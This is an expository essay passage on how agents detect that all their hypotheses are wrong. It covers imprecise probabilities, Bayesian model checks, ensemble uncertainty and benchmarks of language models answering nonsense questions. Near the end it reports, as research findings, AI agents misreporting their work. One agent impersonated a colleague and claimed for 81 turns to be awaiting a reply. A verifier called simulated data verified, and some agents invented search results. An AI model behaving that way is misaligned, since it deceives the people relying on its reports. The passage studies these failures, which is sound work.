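Comparing two acts that each have an interval is harder. Vinding tentatively proposes favoring the act whose interval has the higher midpoint, unless one act is better under every distribution. The table shows a case with four distributions, where Z is a background effect that occurs whichever act the agent chooses.

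| | Expected values under the four distributions | Interval | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | [−1, 1] | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | [−2, 0] | −1 |
| A with Z | 0, −2, 0, 0 | [−2, 0] | −1 |
| B with Z | −1, −1, 1, −1 | [−1, 1] | 0 |

Z adds the same amount to both acts under each distribution but reverses their order. Vinding thinks this may be tolerable. Jesse Clifton, another judge, thinks it is a serious flaw. He also notes that taking the midpoint of the difference instead can rank A over B, B over C, and C over A.

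DiGiovanni mainly answers that the endpoints are too vague even for a verdict by degrees. In the first example, moving the lower limit from −1.9 to −2.9 changes *D* from 0.17 to −0.04, so the weak reason now favors B. This answer succeeds against Vinding's measure in close cases, but it is a weaker defense of a rule that treats the interval [−0.001, 1,000,000] the same as [−1,000,000, 1,000,000].

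### Whether the demand is reasonable

Another entry argues that the normative premise is unmotivated, because it assumes that impartiality means weighing all possible consequences. A judge is impartial by being competent, diligent and free from bias, without foreseeing everything a ruling might lead to. But DiGiovanni is addressing people who do care about all the consequences, and a different definition of impartiality gives them no way to compare those consequences.

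A related complaint is that the premise sets too high a standard. A weak chess player cannot know what a grandmaster would play, but may still have a good reason to defend the king. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) similarly likens DiGiovanni's worry to radical scepticism, which demands proof and so would deprive people of nearly all their beliefs. DiGiovanni replies that he requires only that the balance of reasons favor one act, not knowledge or proof. The chess player meets that standard, since defending a threatened king is often what a grandmaster would do.

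Elliott Thornley, in an essay that won first prize, accepts DiGiovanni's framework but disputes his conclusion. Suppose an agent's probabilities for some claim range from below 1% to above 99%. It can save 100 lives if the claim is true, save 100 lives if the claim is false, or save one life for certain. No option beats another under every probability in that range. But if the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the two gambles, it saves 50 lives on average whatever the probability is. This is always better than saving one life, so some acts are better than others after all.

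Thornley generalizes this by showing that, under fairly mild conditions, an act that is not best under any distribution is always worse than some lottery over other acts. He concludes that an agent may choose any act that is uniquely best under at least one distribution, so it can pick a reasonable distribution and maximize expected value. Aldred and Tremlett report that Clifton finds the argument interesting but thinks that being best under one distribution is weak support for an act, because the same act may be terrible under another. Thornley refutes the claim that no act is ever better than another, but his rule permits both A and B in the first example.

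In the essay that shared second prize with Vinding's, the agent considers consequences person by person. It sets aside everyone for whom it cannot tell which act is better, and bases its choice on the effects on the remaining people. DiGiovanni is sympathetic but doubts that this will settle real choices. A donation to a malaria charity seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, so the agent still faces a conflict between their interests.

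### Exploring and keeping options open

An agent that is uncertain but not confused has no reason to explore if the same act is best under all its hypotheses. Suppose the repair agent decides that any of the three causes it is considering would justify buying a new pump for $2,000. Renting one for a week costs $100, and nothing the agent learned from doing so could change its decision, so it buys the pump.

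An agent that suspects a cause outside its list should rent first. If there is a 20% chance of a cause that would stop any pump, the trial saves an expected 0.2 × $2,000, or $400. An orthodox Bayesian with a catch-all hypothesis would reason the same way. Admitting that the list may be incomplete changes the decision here, whether or not one calls that a state separate from uncertainty.

DiGiovanni's rule does not imply that a confused agent should also keep its options open. Suppose that in the first example the agent can wait to learn the true advantage of A, which will be either −1.9 or 2.7, and that waiting reduces its payoff by 0.1. An agent that gives each figure a probability of 1/2 should wait, because doing A now is worth 0.4 more than doing B, while waiting is worth 0.5 × 2.7 − 0.1, or 1.25, more than doing B. Now suppose the agent's set includes distributions that are certain of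 either figure. If the advantage is 2.7, waiting is 0.1 worse than doing A at once. If it is −1.9, waiting is 0.1 worse than doing B at once. Waiting therefore does not beat A under every distribution, or B under every distribution, so this agent has a less clear reason to wait than one that treats its confusion as ordinary uncertainty.

Vinding argues that building up flexible resources is a good choice for confused altruists, because it lets them act later on considerations they have not thought of yet. DiGiovanni replies that any real way of doing so has side effects, which may be just as hard to evaluate as the effects of acting now. *The Learning Trap* (2026) examines the question using simulated agents, some with precise probabilities and some with imprecise ones. A critic granted that exploring first and acting later would be worthwhile over a long enough period, but pointed out that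 an agent may not know how long it has.

Ben West's *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (2026) suggests that an agent often has the relevant facts but has not finished working out what they imply. A chess player sees a capture that wins a pawn, then notices a pin that makes the capture a blunder. Such an agent can record how often further thought reverses its verdict. If reversals become rare, it has some reason to stop thinking and act. This stopping rule can mislead an agent that keeps searching in the same place.

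### Planning for awareness to grow

Steele and Stefánsson explain how an agent can plan for discoveries it cannot yet describe. They start from the philosopher Laurie Paul's claim that principles of rational choice give no guidance on decisions such as whether to have a child, because people cannot know beforehand what being a parent will be like. Steele and Stefánsson treat this as a decision in which the person expects their awareness to grow, and they add a column headed "??" to the usual decision table for whatever the person cannot specify.

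| | Possibilities the person can describe (80%) | ?? (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Have a child | 5 | *u* |
| Remain childless | 0 | 0 |

Someone who prefers to remain childless overall must value *u* at less than −20, because the first column contributes 0.8 × 5, or 4. Their preference reveals this value but does not show how they should arrive at it. Steele and Stefánsson propose a principle called Awareness Reflection. If *v* is the person's present value function and *v*⁺ is one they might have once they are more aware, then for any option *f* and event *E*,

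$$v(f(E) \mid v^+) = v^+(f(E))$$

In other words, the person defers to their more aware self. The averaging that gave the Aitions a value for their discovery follows from this principle, provided the person is sure their awareness will grow, expects the probabilities of the events to stay the same, and does not care which values they end up with. Suppose they think there is a 1/4 chance that *u* would be −40 for their more aware self and a 3/4 chance that it would be 10. The average is −2.5, so having a child is worth 4 − 0.5 = 3.5.

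The principle does not require anyone to defer to a future self whose judgment has become worse in some other way. An AI agent that expects retraining to give it new concepts but also corrupt its goals would have no reason to adopt the corrupted goals in advance.

DiGiovanni's objection can also apply here, because the average requires probabilities for the more aware self's answers. If the person can say only that the chance of −40 is between 10% and 90%, the value of having a child lies anywhere from −3 to 5. Steele and Stefánsson's method therefore helps most when the agent has some basis for predicting how discoveries will change its evaluations. A repair agent that has met many unfamiliar faults may have such a basis, but someone trying to improve the far future has never seen how such an attempt turned out.

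## Whether an agent can detect from the inside that all its hypotheses fail

An agent has reason to rent a pump or leave room for discoveries only if it suspects that all its hypotheses are false. That suspicion often comes from outside, for example from an electrician or from records of past faults. An agent can sometimes also form it from the data alone, by checking whether its hypotheses predict as well as they would if one of them were true.

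### Surprise and expected surprise

The surprise of data D under a hypothesis H is −log₂ P(D | H), measured in bits. A result with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprise of 10 bits. If H is true, the average surprise is the entropy of H:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{surprise}] = -\sum_{d} P(d \mid H)\,\log_2 P(d \mid H)$$

In these terms, what Arbital calls strict confusion is an actual surprise far above this average.

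Suppose an agent believes that a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and 100 tosses give 50 heads and 50 tails. Each head has a surprise of 0.152 bits and each tail 3.32 bits. The agent expected a total surprise of 90 × 0.152 + 10 × 3.32, or about 47 bits, but got 50 × 0.152 + 50 × 3.32, or about 174. Under its hypothesis, the total has a standard deviation of 9.5 bits, so the result is 13 standard deviations too high. The agent can conclude that its hypothesis is wrong without having thought of a fair coin or any other alternative.

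| Hypothesis | Result of 100 tosses | Expected surprise (bits) | Actual surprise (bits) | Standard deviations from expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% heads | 90 heads | 46.9 | 46.9 | 0 |
| 90% heads | 50 heads | 46.9 | 173.7 | +13.3 |
| 90% heads | 100 heads | 46.9 | 15.2 | −3.3 |
| Fair coin | Any sequence | 100 | 100 | Always equal |

The repair agent could have run this test too. To reach 98%, it divided by a total that corresponds to 21.5 bits of surprise. Readings typical of a worn bearing would have given about 8 bits.

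The 13 standard deviations measure the strength of the evidence against the hypothesis, not the size of its error. After 160,000 tosses, a coin that lands heads 89% of the time would also be 13 standard deviations from an expected 90%, although the difference would rarely matter. Gelman and Shalizi observe that with enough data an analyst could reject any model now used in social science. The excess surprise per toss is a better guide to whether the error matters. It is 1.27 bits for the coin that gave 50 heads and 0.03 bits for the 89% coin.

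### Patterns that cost no extra surprise

Under the fair-coin hypothesis, every sequence of 100 tosses has a surprise of 100 bits, so the actual surprise always equals the expected surprise. If the coin repeats the pattern TTHH for 100 tosses, the test does not detect a problem, even though hardly anyone would still believe the coin was fair.

The agent can detect the pattern by calculating a suitable statistic, which is a number computed from the data, and comparing it with what the hypothesis implies. The number of heads and the number of switches between sides don't reveal the pattern, because 50 heads in 100 tosses and 49 switches in 99 opportunities are both normal for a fair coin. The number of tosses that match the one two places before does reveal it, because none of the 98 pairs match. With a fair coin, about half would match, and the probability that none would is 2⁻⁹⁸.

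The agent can also detect the failure by considering a rival hypothesis. "Two tails, then two heads, repeating" gives the sequence a probability of 1, which is 2¹⁰⁰ times its probability under the fair coin and enough to outweigh almost any prior against the pattern. With either method, the agent must first think of the pattern itself or a statistic that is sensitive to it.

The agent also has to be careful about choosing a statistic after it sees the result, because anyone who looks long enough will find some way in which the result was improbable. Arbital gives the example of a critic who points out that the first four tosses of an ordinary-looking sequence form a palindrome, and so do the next five. A fair coin produces both palindromes only one time in 16, but nobody had chosen palindromes as the test beforehand.

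Arbital presents strict confusion as a way for Bayesians to say that something is wrong without dividing up the possible results like this, and while reasoning only from the data they observed. But the expected surprise is an average that includes data the agent might have observed but did not, so this isn't quite right. Suppose a coin lands HHHHHT. If the agent had planned to toss it six times, the expected surprise under the fair-coin hypothesis is 6 bits, which matches the actual surprise. If the agent had planned to stop at the first tail, the actual surprise is still 6 bits, but the expected surprise is only 2 bits, and the probability of a surprise of 6 bits or more is 1 in 32. The tosses are the same in both cases, and Bayes' rule gives the same posterior for the coin's bias. A commenter on Arbital's entry calls the concept "extra-Bayesian" because it uses the probabilities of unobserved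 data, but says this isn't a problem as long as Bayesians admit it.

### Checking a model against its own predictions

The statistician George Box had made a similar comparison the basis of a general method in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, restates it. A model consists of assumptions A, which include the prior for any unknown quantity θ. The joint probability of θ and the data *y* splits into two factors:

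$$p(y, \theta \mid A) = p(\theta \mid y, A)\; p(y \mid A)$$

The posterior, p(θ | *y*, A), is for estimating θ on the assumption that the model is right. The other factor, p(*y* | A), is for criticizing the model. It is the same total that cancels out of the repair agent's posterior. Box asks how probable it was, if the assumptions are true, that the data would be at least as improbable as the data that came in:

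$$\Pr\{\,p(y \mid A) \le p(y_{\text{observed}} \mid A)\,\}$$

In Box's example, an investigator expects a success rate of about 20%, with a prior equivalent to 20 earlier trials. Ten new trials give eight successes. The posterior centres on a success rate of 40%, which looks like a reasonable compromise but resembles neither the prior nor the data. Box points out that calculating the posterior does not reveal this conflict. The check reveals it, because results at least this improbable have a total probability of only 0.0013 under the model.

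According to *The Posterior Predictive Null* (2021), the most common check today uses the posterior in place of the prior. Gelman and Shalizi describe how it works. The analyst draws values of θ from the posterior, uses each to simulate a new data set of the same size as the real one, and compares the simulations with the real data. If T is a statistic for which large values indicate a poor fit, the result is

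$$\Pr\left(T(y^{\text{rep}}) > T(y) \mid y\right)$$

where *y*ʳᵉᵖ stands for the simulated data. A very small value means that the fitted model hardly ever produces data as extreme as the real data.

Gelman and Shalizi give an example from research on American elections. Their first model let some states lean more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect on voting in all of them. Graphs of the data against the model showed a poor fit. When they let the effect of income vary, they found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

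Critics say that these checks use the data twice, first to fit the model and then to test it, and so have little power to reject it. In Box's example, if the investigator simulates new trials from the posterior, eight or more successes come up about 2.6% of the time, 20 times as often as under the prior, because the posterior has already moved toward the data. Gelman replies in *Gelman at the PSA* (2016) that a check with low power concerns an aspect of the data that the model fits almost automatically. This is a good answer for an analyst who wants a model that reproduces the data, but Box's version is the better test for an agent checking whether its original assumptions were sound.

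### Whether such checks are Bayesian

Gelman and Shalizi call their method a non-Bayesian way of checking Bayesian models. They note that the statisticians who argue over the power of these checks all want a way to reject a model without a specific alternative. The standard Bayesian view doesn't allow for this, because it reduces inference to comparing the probabilities of hypotheses.

Box considered whether comparing models' posterior probabilities could replace checking the models against the data. Suppose three models have posteriors of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, and a fourth, which nobody has thought of, is a thousand times more probable given the data than the three together. Including the fourth would cut the leading model's posterior from 0.998 to about 0.001. Box thought a check on the leading model would probably have shown that it was unacceptable. The differences between its predictions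 and the data might also have given clues to the fourth.

Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that analysts need to look beyond their initial models, but thinks they can do so with Bayesian methods. In one example, Kruschke fits a straight line to 50 points that seem to curve slightly upward. The test statistic for curvature compares the two end points and the two middle points with the line. In 11.6% of simulations from the line, the statistic is at least as large as it is for the real data, so the check does not reject the line. Kruschke then adds a curvature term to the model and allows for outliers. The estimate for the new term is 0.23, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.26, and the points did come from a curve of this kind. Kruschke concludes that analysts should skip the arbitrary statistic and estimate the larger model.

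The statistic in this example was weak because it used only four of the 50 points. Kruschke's method also begins after somebody has noticed the curve. Kruschke suggests that noticing may itself be Bayesian, with the mind comparing what it sees against a vast library of patterns. If so, an agent has a larger hypothesis space than the one it wrote down, but it still cannot notice a pattern missing from its library.

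Others have looked for a middle position. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, keep Bayesian confirmation as the central method but want its users to ask whether its results can reasonably support conclusions about the real world. In an argument presented in *Bickel’s defense of significance testing on the basis of Bayesian model checking* (2021), the statistician David Bickel considers cases where a significance test counts strongly against a hypothesis that still has a fairly high posterior. Because the Bayesian model behind that posterior would have given such an extreme result a low probability in advance, Bickel suggests that the model may need revision.

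For an AI agent, the label matters less than who does the check. In *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’*, Gelman and Shalizi (2013) imagine programming an AI system to do Bayesian data analysis. They expect inference to be easy, and they can just about imagine the system building larger models out of an alphabet of smaller ones. But they do not see how it would judge the difference between simulated and real data without a "homunculus" to look at the graphs. They also admit they have no rule for when a difference is large enough to act on. A language model could now fill the role of the homunculus, provided it notices what is wrong with the graphs.

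An orthodox Bayesian can also update on a failed check, as the repair agent with good records did when its readings matched nothing on its list.

### Measuring ignorance by disagreement

Neural networks don't usually have an explicit list of hypotheses. Machine-learning researchers divide a network's uncertainty into an aleatoric part, which comes from randomness in the data, and an epistemic part, which comes from lack of knowledge. A common way to estimate the epistemic part is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree. In a deep ensemble, the networks learn from the same data but start from different random weights. Bayesian methods sample networks from an approximate posterior instead. Both approaches produce a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over probabilistic predictions.

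Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the usual formulas. If *z* networks make predictions *h*₁(*x*), …, *h*_z(*x*) for an input *x*, and ENT is entropy, then

$$\underbrace{\text{ENT}\Big(\tfrac{1}{z}\sum_i h_i(x)\Big)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{z}\sum_i \text{ENT}(h_i(x))}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \text{epistemic}$$

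Suppose two networks each give heads a probability of 50%. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one network instead gives heads a probability of 99% and the other 1%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but only 0.08 bits are aleatoric and 0.92 are epistemic.

Disagreement is a poor guide when all the networks share a wrong assumption. For example, if the "networks" are just straight lines, the truth is *y* = *x*², and plenty of data are spread evenly over values of *x* between 0 and 1, every fitted line is close to *y* = *x* − 1/6. At *x* = 3 the lines all give about 2.8, while the true value is 9. More data from the same range would bring the lines closer together without reducing this error. Sokol and colleagues illustrate the problem with classifiers, where a point far from any training data gets a confident label if the only candidates are straight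 boundaries, but not if curved boundaries are allowed too.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty are therefore fundamentally incomplete. For a network that predicts a number, the average squared error is the sum of three parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Noise is the randomness in the data. Bias is the difference between the truth and the average prediction of all the networks that the training method could have produced. Variance is the spread of individual networks around that average. Bias and variance both reflect a lack of knowledge, but disagreement between networks measures only variance. A deep ensemble captures only part of the variance, because its networks share one data set and their disagreement does not reflect how the predictions would have differed with other data.

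Jiménez and colleagues test this on an artificial curve that oscillates rapidly on the left and is smooth on the right, with noise that increases toward the right. They train a deep ensemble of ten networks and a reference group of 200, ten on each of 20 separate data sets.

| | Training examples | Variance | Spread (square root of variance) | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 100 | 0.007 | 0.08 | 0.147 |
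| Deep ensemble | 500 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.100 |
| Reference group | 100 | 0.041 | 0.20 | 0.084 |
| Reference group | 500 | 0.013 | 0.11 | 0.044 |

With 500 examples, the ensemble's spread is about half that of the reference group and smaller than its own bias. On the left, the networks miss the oscillations but agree with each other, so the epistemic estimate stays low. Their noise estimates also include their own errors. If a network learns to predict its own squared error, and its prediction is off by 0.5 where the true noise variance is 0.01, it will estimate a noise variance of 0.25 + 0.01, or 0.26. A user would wrongly conclude that the data there are random and that more knowledge would not help, when the curve has almost no noise.

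These networks can in principle represent nearly any curve, so their hypothesis space may include the true one. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the bias to limited data and to the techniques that keep networks simple during training. The networks are more like an agent that has a manual but hasn't used it than one whose hypotheses all exclude the truth.

The position paper recommends treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and measuring bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. The first recommendation fits deep ensembles but not every method in the experiments, because an estimate can be far too high as well as far too low. With 100 examples, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a Bayesian method, had an average variance of 2.131, about 50 times that of the reference group.

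### Testing the estimates against outcomes

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a way to tell when an ensemble's disagreement can be trusted. The method groups inputs that receive the same set of predictions from the networks on a yes-or-no question. The ensemble is epistemically calibrated if, in every group, the share of cases where the answer is yes equals the average prediction. Hoarau proves that this holds exactly when the variance of the predictions in each group equals their average squared difference from the true share.

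Suppose half the networks predict 60% and half predict 80%, so the average is 70% and the variance is 0.01. If the answer is yes in 70% of these cases, every network is off by 0.1. The average squared error then equals the variance, and the ensemble passes the test. If the answer is yes in 90% of them, the errors are 0.3 and 0.1, and the average squared error is 0.05. This exceeds the variance by 0.04, which is the square of the bias, 0.2. The test can therefore detect some of the bias that disagreement among the networks does not measure.

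Hoarau calls this complementary to the position paper by Jiménez and colleagues, who argue that disagreement cannot capture all epistemic uncertainty. Hoarau agrees that a calibrated ensemble's disagreement cannot encode bias, and proves that this disagreement carries no information about the answer beyond the average prediction. But Hoarau thinks users can still trust such an ensemble on the groups of cases where it passes.

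That trust is justified only on average. Suppose every network in an ensemble answers 70% to every question, but the true probability is 100% for half the questions and 40% for the other half. The average is 70%, so the ensemble is perfectly calibrated. Its networks never disagree, yet its predictions don't distinguish the two kinds of question. Calibration only rules out average bias within each group of questions that receive the same prediction, and here all the questions fall into one group.

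In Hoarau's experiments, methods did better when their assumptions suited the data. Bayesian logistic regression, which separates classes with a straight boundary, was almost perfectly calibrated on artificial data that such a boundary suits. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, it was the second worst of the methods designed to represent uncertainty by variance. The test also needs correct answers for cases like the ones the ensemble will face. With these answers, an agent can discover bias that it could not find by comparing its networks with each other, but it does not have them in a new setting.

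### Inputs unlike the training data

A system in a new setting might at least recognize that the setting is new. One approach is to train a model of the inputs themselves and flag any input to which it gives a low probability. This failed badly on images. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) discusses a model trained on CIFAR-10 that gives higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to its own training images. Yet the images it generates never look like house numbers.

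Similarly, the most probable sequence of 100 flips of the 90%-heads coin is all heads, with a surprise of only 15 bits. But the coin will almost never produce it, because typical sequences have about ten tails. A test that checks only for too much surprise would accept 100 heads as an excellent fit, even though the surprise is 3.3 standard deviations below its expected value.

Nalisnick and colleagues therefore test in both directions. For a batch of M inputs, they calculate

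$$\left|\, \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) \;-\; \text{entropy of the model} \,\right|$$

and flag the batch if the result exceeds a threshold. They estimate the entropy from the average surprise of the training data. To set the threshold, they draw many random batches from familiar data that they kept out of training and choose a value that 99% of those batches stay below. The test caught the unfamiliar images in several of the cases that had defeated the earlier approach, though the results for the same pair of image collections varied drastically from one type of model to another.

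The test can fail if everything typical of the unfamiliar source is also typical of the model. The fair coin is the extreme case, since all its sequences are equally typical. Nalisnick and colleagues mention Sabeti and Høst-Madsen's approach, which classifies data as atypical if some other code can describe them in fewer bits than the model implies. This can detect the TTHH sequence, because "Repeat TTHH 25 times" might take 40 bits in a suitable code, compared with 100 under the model. If the agent fixed the code beforehand, a fair coin has a probability of at most 2⁻⁶⁰ of producing a sequence that the code shortens by at least 60 bits. The code acts as a large set of rival hypotheses, and it only shortens the patterns that somebody designed it to shorten. Nalisnick and colleagues add that Sabeti and Høst-Madsen's version relies on strong assumptions and does not extend to deep networks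 without drastic approximations.

Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data in a network's internal representation. Jiménez and colleagues note that these distances tend to be larger where predictions are unreliable but do not account for systematic bias. They also cite a 2025 argument by Li and colleagues that using uncertainty or distance to detect inputs from a new source may be ill posed, because neither measures whether the source is new. For example, a classifier may be unsure about a blurred photograph of a familiar animal but confident about a sharp photograph of an animal it has never seen.

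Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss a lot of confusion. For example, the ensemble missed the oscillations on inputs from the same range as its training data. The detector could also flag an agent that isn't confused, since an agent may have the right hypothesis about a pump unlike any it has seen.

### Robots that doubted their explanations

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, applied the idea of an absolute test to a robot that learns what a person wants. When the person pushes the robot's arm, the robot considers several hypotheses θ about the person's goal. It also estimates a number β for how closely the person's pushes follow that goal. In simplified form,

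$$P(\text{push} \mid \theta, \beta) \propto e^{-\beta\, c_\theta(\text{push})}$$

where *c*_θ is the cost of the push to someone with goal θ. If β is high, the person nearly always chooses the cheapest push. If β is zero, all pushes are equally likely and a push reveals nothing about the goal. When no hypothesis makes a push look sensible, the estimate of β falls and the robot learns little from the push.

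Suppose the robot thinks the person is equally likely to want the arm higher or lower, and that β is equally likely to be 5 or 0. The person can push up, down, left or right. The push that suits the goal has a penalty of 0, and the others have a penalty of 1. The person pushes left to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop, but the robot has no concept of a laptop. Under either goal, a push to the left has a probability of 0.7% if β is 5 and 25% if β is 0. The robot therefore becomes 97% sure that β is 0 and still gives each goal a probability of 50%, whereas an ordinary learner might have treated the push as evidence for one of them.

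Setting β to zero works like a catch-all hypothesis with a definite likelihood, 1/4 for each push. The robot can assign this likelihood because it knows all four directions in which the person might push. But a low β could mean either that the person is clumsy or that the robot lacks the right concept, so the robot cannot tell whether to ignore the push or ask what the person meant. The method also works only if the robot's hypotheses explain the push badly. If the person lifts the arm over the laptop instead, the probability that they want the arm higher rises from 50% to 83%, and the robot has less reason than before to think that a hypothesis is missing.

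## Whether current language models notice when their picture is wrong

The robot that learned from pushes had a number, β, that fell when its hypotheses explained a push badly. Users of a language model usually have only its words to go by, so researchers have looked in those words for signs that the model notices when something is wrong. Some ask models nonsensical questions and count how often the models object. Others read the records of agents that failed partway through a task, looking for any point where the agent doubted the mistaken belief that caused the failure.

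### Questions that make no sense

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench is a test of 100 nonsense questions written in real technical vocabulary. Its GitHub page, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, lists 40 questions on software and 15 each on finance, law, medicine and physics. The questions use 13 techniques, such as inventing a plausible framework or applying a real mechanism where it does not belong.

*What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026) gives the example of a question about why some software teams release new versions more often than others. Models were asked how much of this variation comes from indentation style and how much from the average length of variable names, after controlling for code age and file size. A Claude model replied that nobody could meaningfully measure this. A Gemini model also objected at first, but then called both features strong proxies for engineering culture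 and answered the question.

A reply gets 2 points if it clearly rejects the premise, 1 if it raises problems but still works with the premise, and 0 if it treats the question as valid. Three judge models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade every reply, and the score is the average of their grades.

In early 2026, Arena, a platform where people compare models' answers, published results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The share of questions that a model clearly rejected ranged from 2% to 91%. The table shows how three labs' models changed over time. The result for GPT-5.5 chat is from May 2026.

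| Lab | Older model | Newer model | Newest model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 43% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 79% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 91% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 12% | GPT-5.4: 48% | GPT-5.5 chat: 34% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 15% | Gemini 3 Pro: 48% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 37% |

All three labs have released newer models since then, so the table shows a trend up to spring 2026, not today's ranking. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every vendor accepted nonsense at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025. Size does not explain the later differences. Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion parameters, rejected 78% of the questions, while DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion, rejected 13%. Arena concludes that labs can train models to reject nonsense, and that larger scale alone is not enough.

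A high score may not reflect good judgment, though. All 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that rejects every question it gets would score 100%. To rule this out, the test would also need sound questions that look strange.

Longer reasoning often did not help. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, an independent analysis of 8,000 replies, compares 25 pairs in which the same model used different amounts of reasoning. More reasoning raised the score in 8 pairs, lowered it in 11 and made no significant difference in 6. Gostev read GPT-5.4's reasoning and found that it would briefly question the premise, then spend many paragraphs trying to solve the problem anyway. He suspects that training has rewarded models heavily for solving problems and much less for recognizing that a problem should not be solved.

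Ashita Orbis attributes part of this effect to the grading. The judges consider whether the answer outweighs the pushback, which puts long replies at a disadvantage, and reasoning made non-Claude models' replies longer. But reasoning added only about 155 characters on average to replies of typically around 4,000. Changes in length and score had a correlation of −0.38, so length accounts for about 14% of the variation, and most of the effect needs another explanation.

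### Noticing a flaw and saying so

Ashita Orbis' main criticism is that BullshitBench conflates detecting nonsense with replying in a particular style. Asked about "fiduciary intensity", Gemini 2.0 Flash pointed out that this was not a standard legal term, then defined it and built a scoring scheme around it. All three judges gave the reply 0, the same score they would have given if the model had noticed nothing wrong.

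To estimate how common this is, Ashita Orbis searched the 3,242 replies in the lowest grade for phrases such as "not a real concept" and found them in 194, or 6%. The true share in the lowest grade could be two or three times higher, because the same search found such phrases in only about a third of the replies that clearly rejected the premise.

Moving those 194 replies up a grade would hardly affect the ranking. Anthropic's average would rise from 1.35 to 1.36, OpenAI's from 0.77 to 0.78 and DeepSeek's from 0.43 to 0.48. Ashita Orbis also accepts that grading what the user sees is defensible, especially for safety. An opening caveat does little to protect someone who asks about a made-up medical concept and gets a treatment plan.

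The judges are another source of error. They disagreed to some extent on 30% of the replies, and GPT-5.2 scored OpenAI's models about 0.26 points higher than the other two judges did.

BullshitBench is less informative about confusion in a model's own hypotheses, because the flaw is in somebody else's question. A model may understand fiduciary duty well and still answer a flawed question about it, perhaps because it defers to the person asking. It would then resemble a repair agent that has a manual on voltage dips but does not open it. A model that passes has compared the question with a sound picture of law or physics. The original repair agent could not have checked its own diagnosis this way, because its picture of the pump was wrong.

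Gostev describes a similar failure in agents. He runs several at once and sometimes sends an instruction meant for one project to an agent working on another. The agent acts on it without pointing out the mismatch.

### Agents that failed partway through a task

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated software company that has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code is stored. The agent renames its own chat account "Alex Turner", sends the question to someone else, and reports for the remaining 81 turns that it is waiting for a reply. The agent may have been unsure when Alex would answer, but its real problem was that it had never asked Alex. Two of its observations showed the mistake.

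Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs from two public collections to find out how common such cases are. In these runs, teams of AI agents had tried to answer research questions or write software. A separate instance of Claude read the whole record of each run. Following a written protocol, it identified the earliest error that led to the failure, then looked for evidence against that error and recorded how the agents responded to that evidence.

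The errors typically occurred about a fifth of the way through a run. In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief or action before the run failed.

| What happened to the contrary evidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| An agent received it but never mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent acknowledged it and carried on | 19 |
| An agent acted on it | 7 |
| No agent saw it | 1 |

In one of the 19 runs, an agent assigned to verify results noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

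Noticing a problem did not lead to recovery either. An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs, and some response followed in 34, usually a new plan or another attempt. Four responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the problem returned in another form. A repair agent would make the same mistake if it responded to the second shutdown by ordering a better bearing.

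These figures come only from failed runs, so we cannot use them to estimate how often agents catch their own mistakes. An agent that saw the evidence and fully recovered would usually have finished the task, and its run would not be in the sample. This makes it less surprising that no response removed the whole error. Even within the sample, agents repaired some errors. In 11 runs, Claude placed the decisive error later than human labellers had. In most of these, the agent had fixed the error that the humans blamed, then failed because of a different one.

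A reader who knows that the run failed can also see contrary evidence more easily. Wang and colleagues did not check Claude's judgments about evidence against human judgments. They did compare its judgments about where the error began with human labels for 88 runs, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of those runs.

Some agents may also have lost the chance to correct themselves. In about 16 runs, a content filter cut off the agent in charge, and the test software then printed a final answer that no agent had given. All the runs took place in sandboxes. Researchers published both collections in 2025, so the results may not hold for the latest models.

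In 42% of the runs, an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information, and in 26% it made something up, such as a search result. Most of the errors were not cases of a missing hypothesis. An agent that invents a search result should easily be able to imagine that it never ran the search, but it does not consider this later, when the result conflicts with what it sees.

### Agents whose inputs somebody altered

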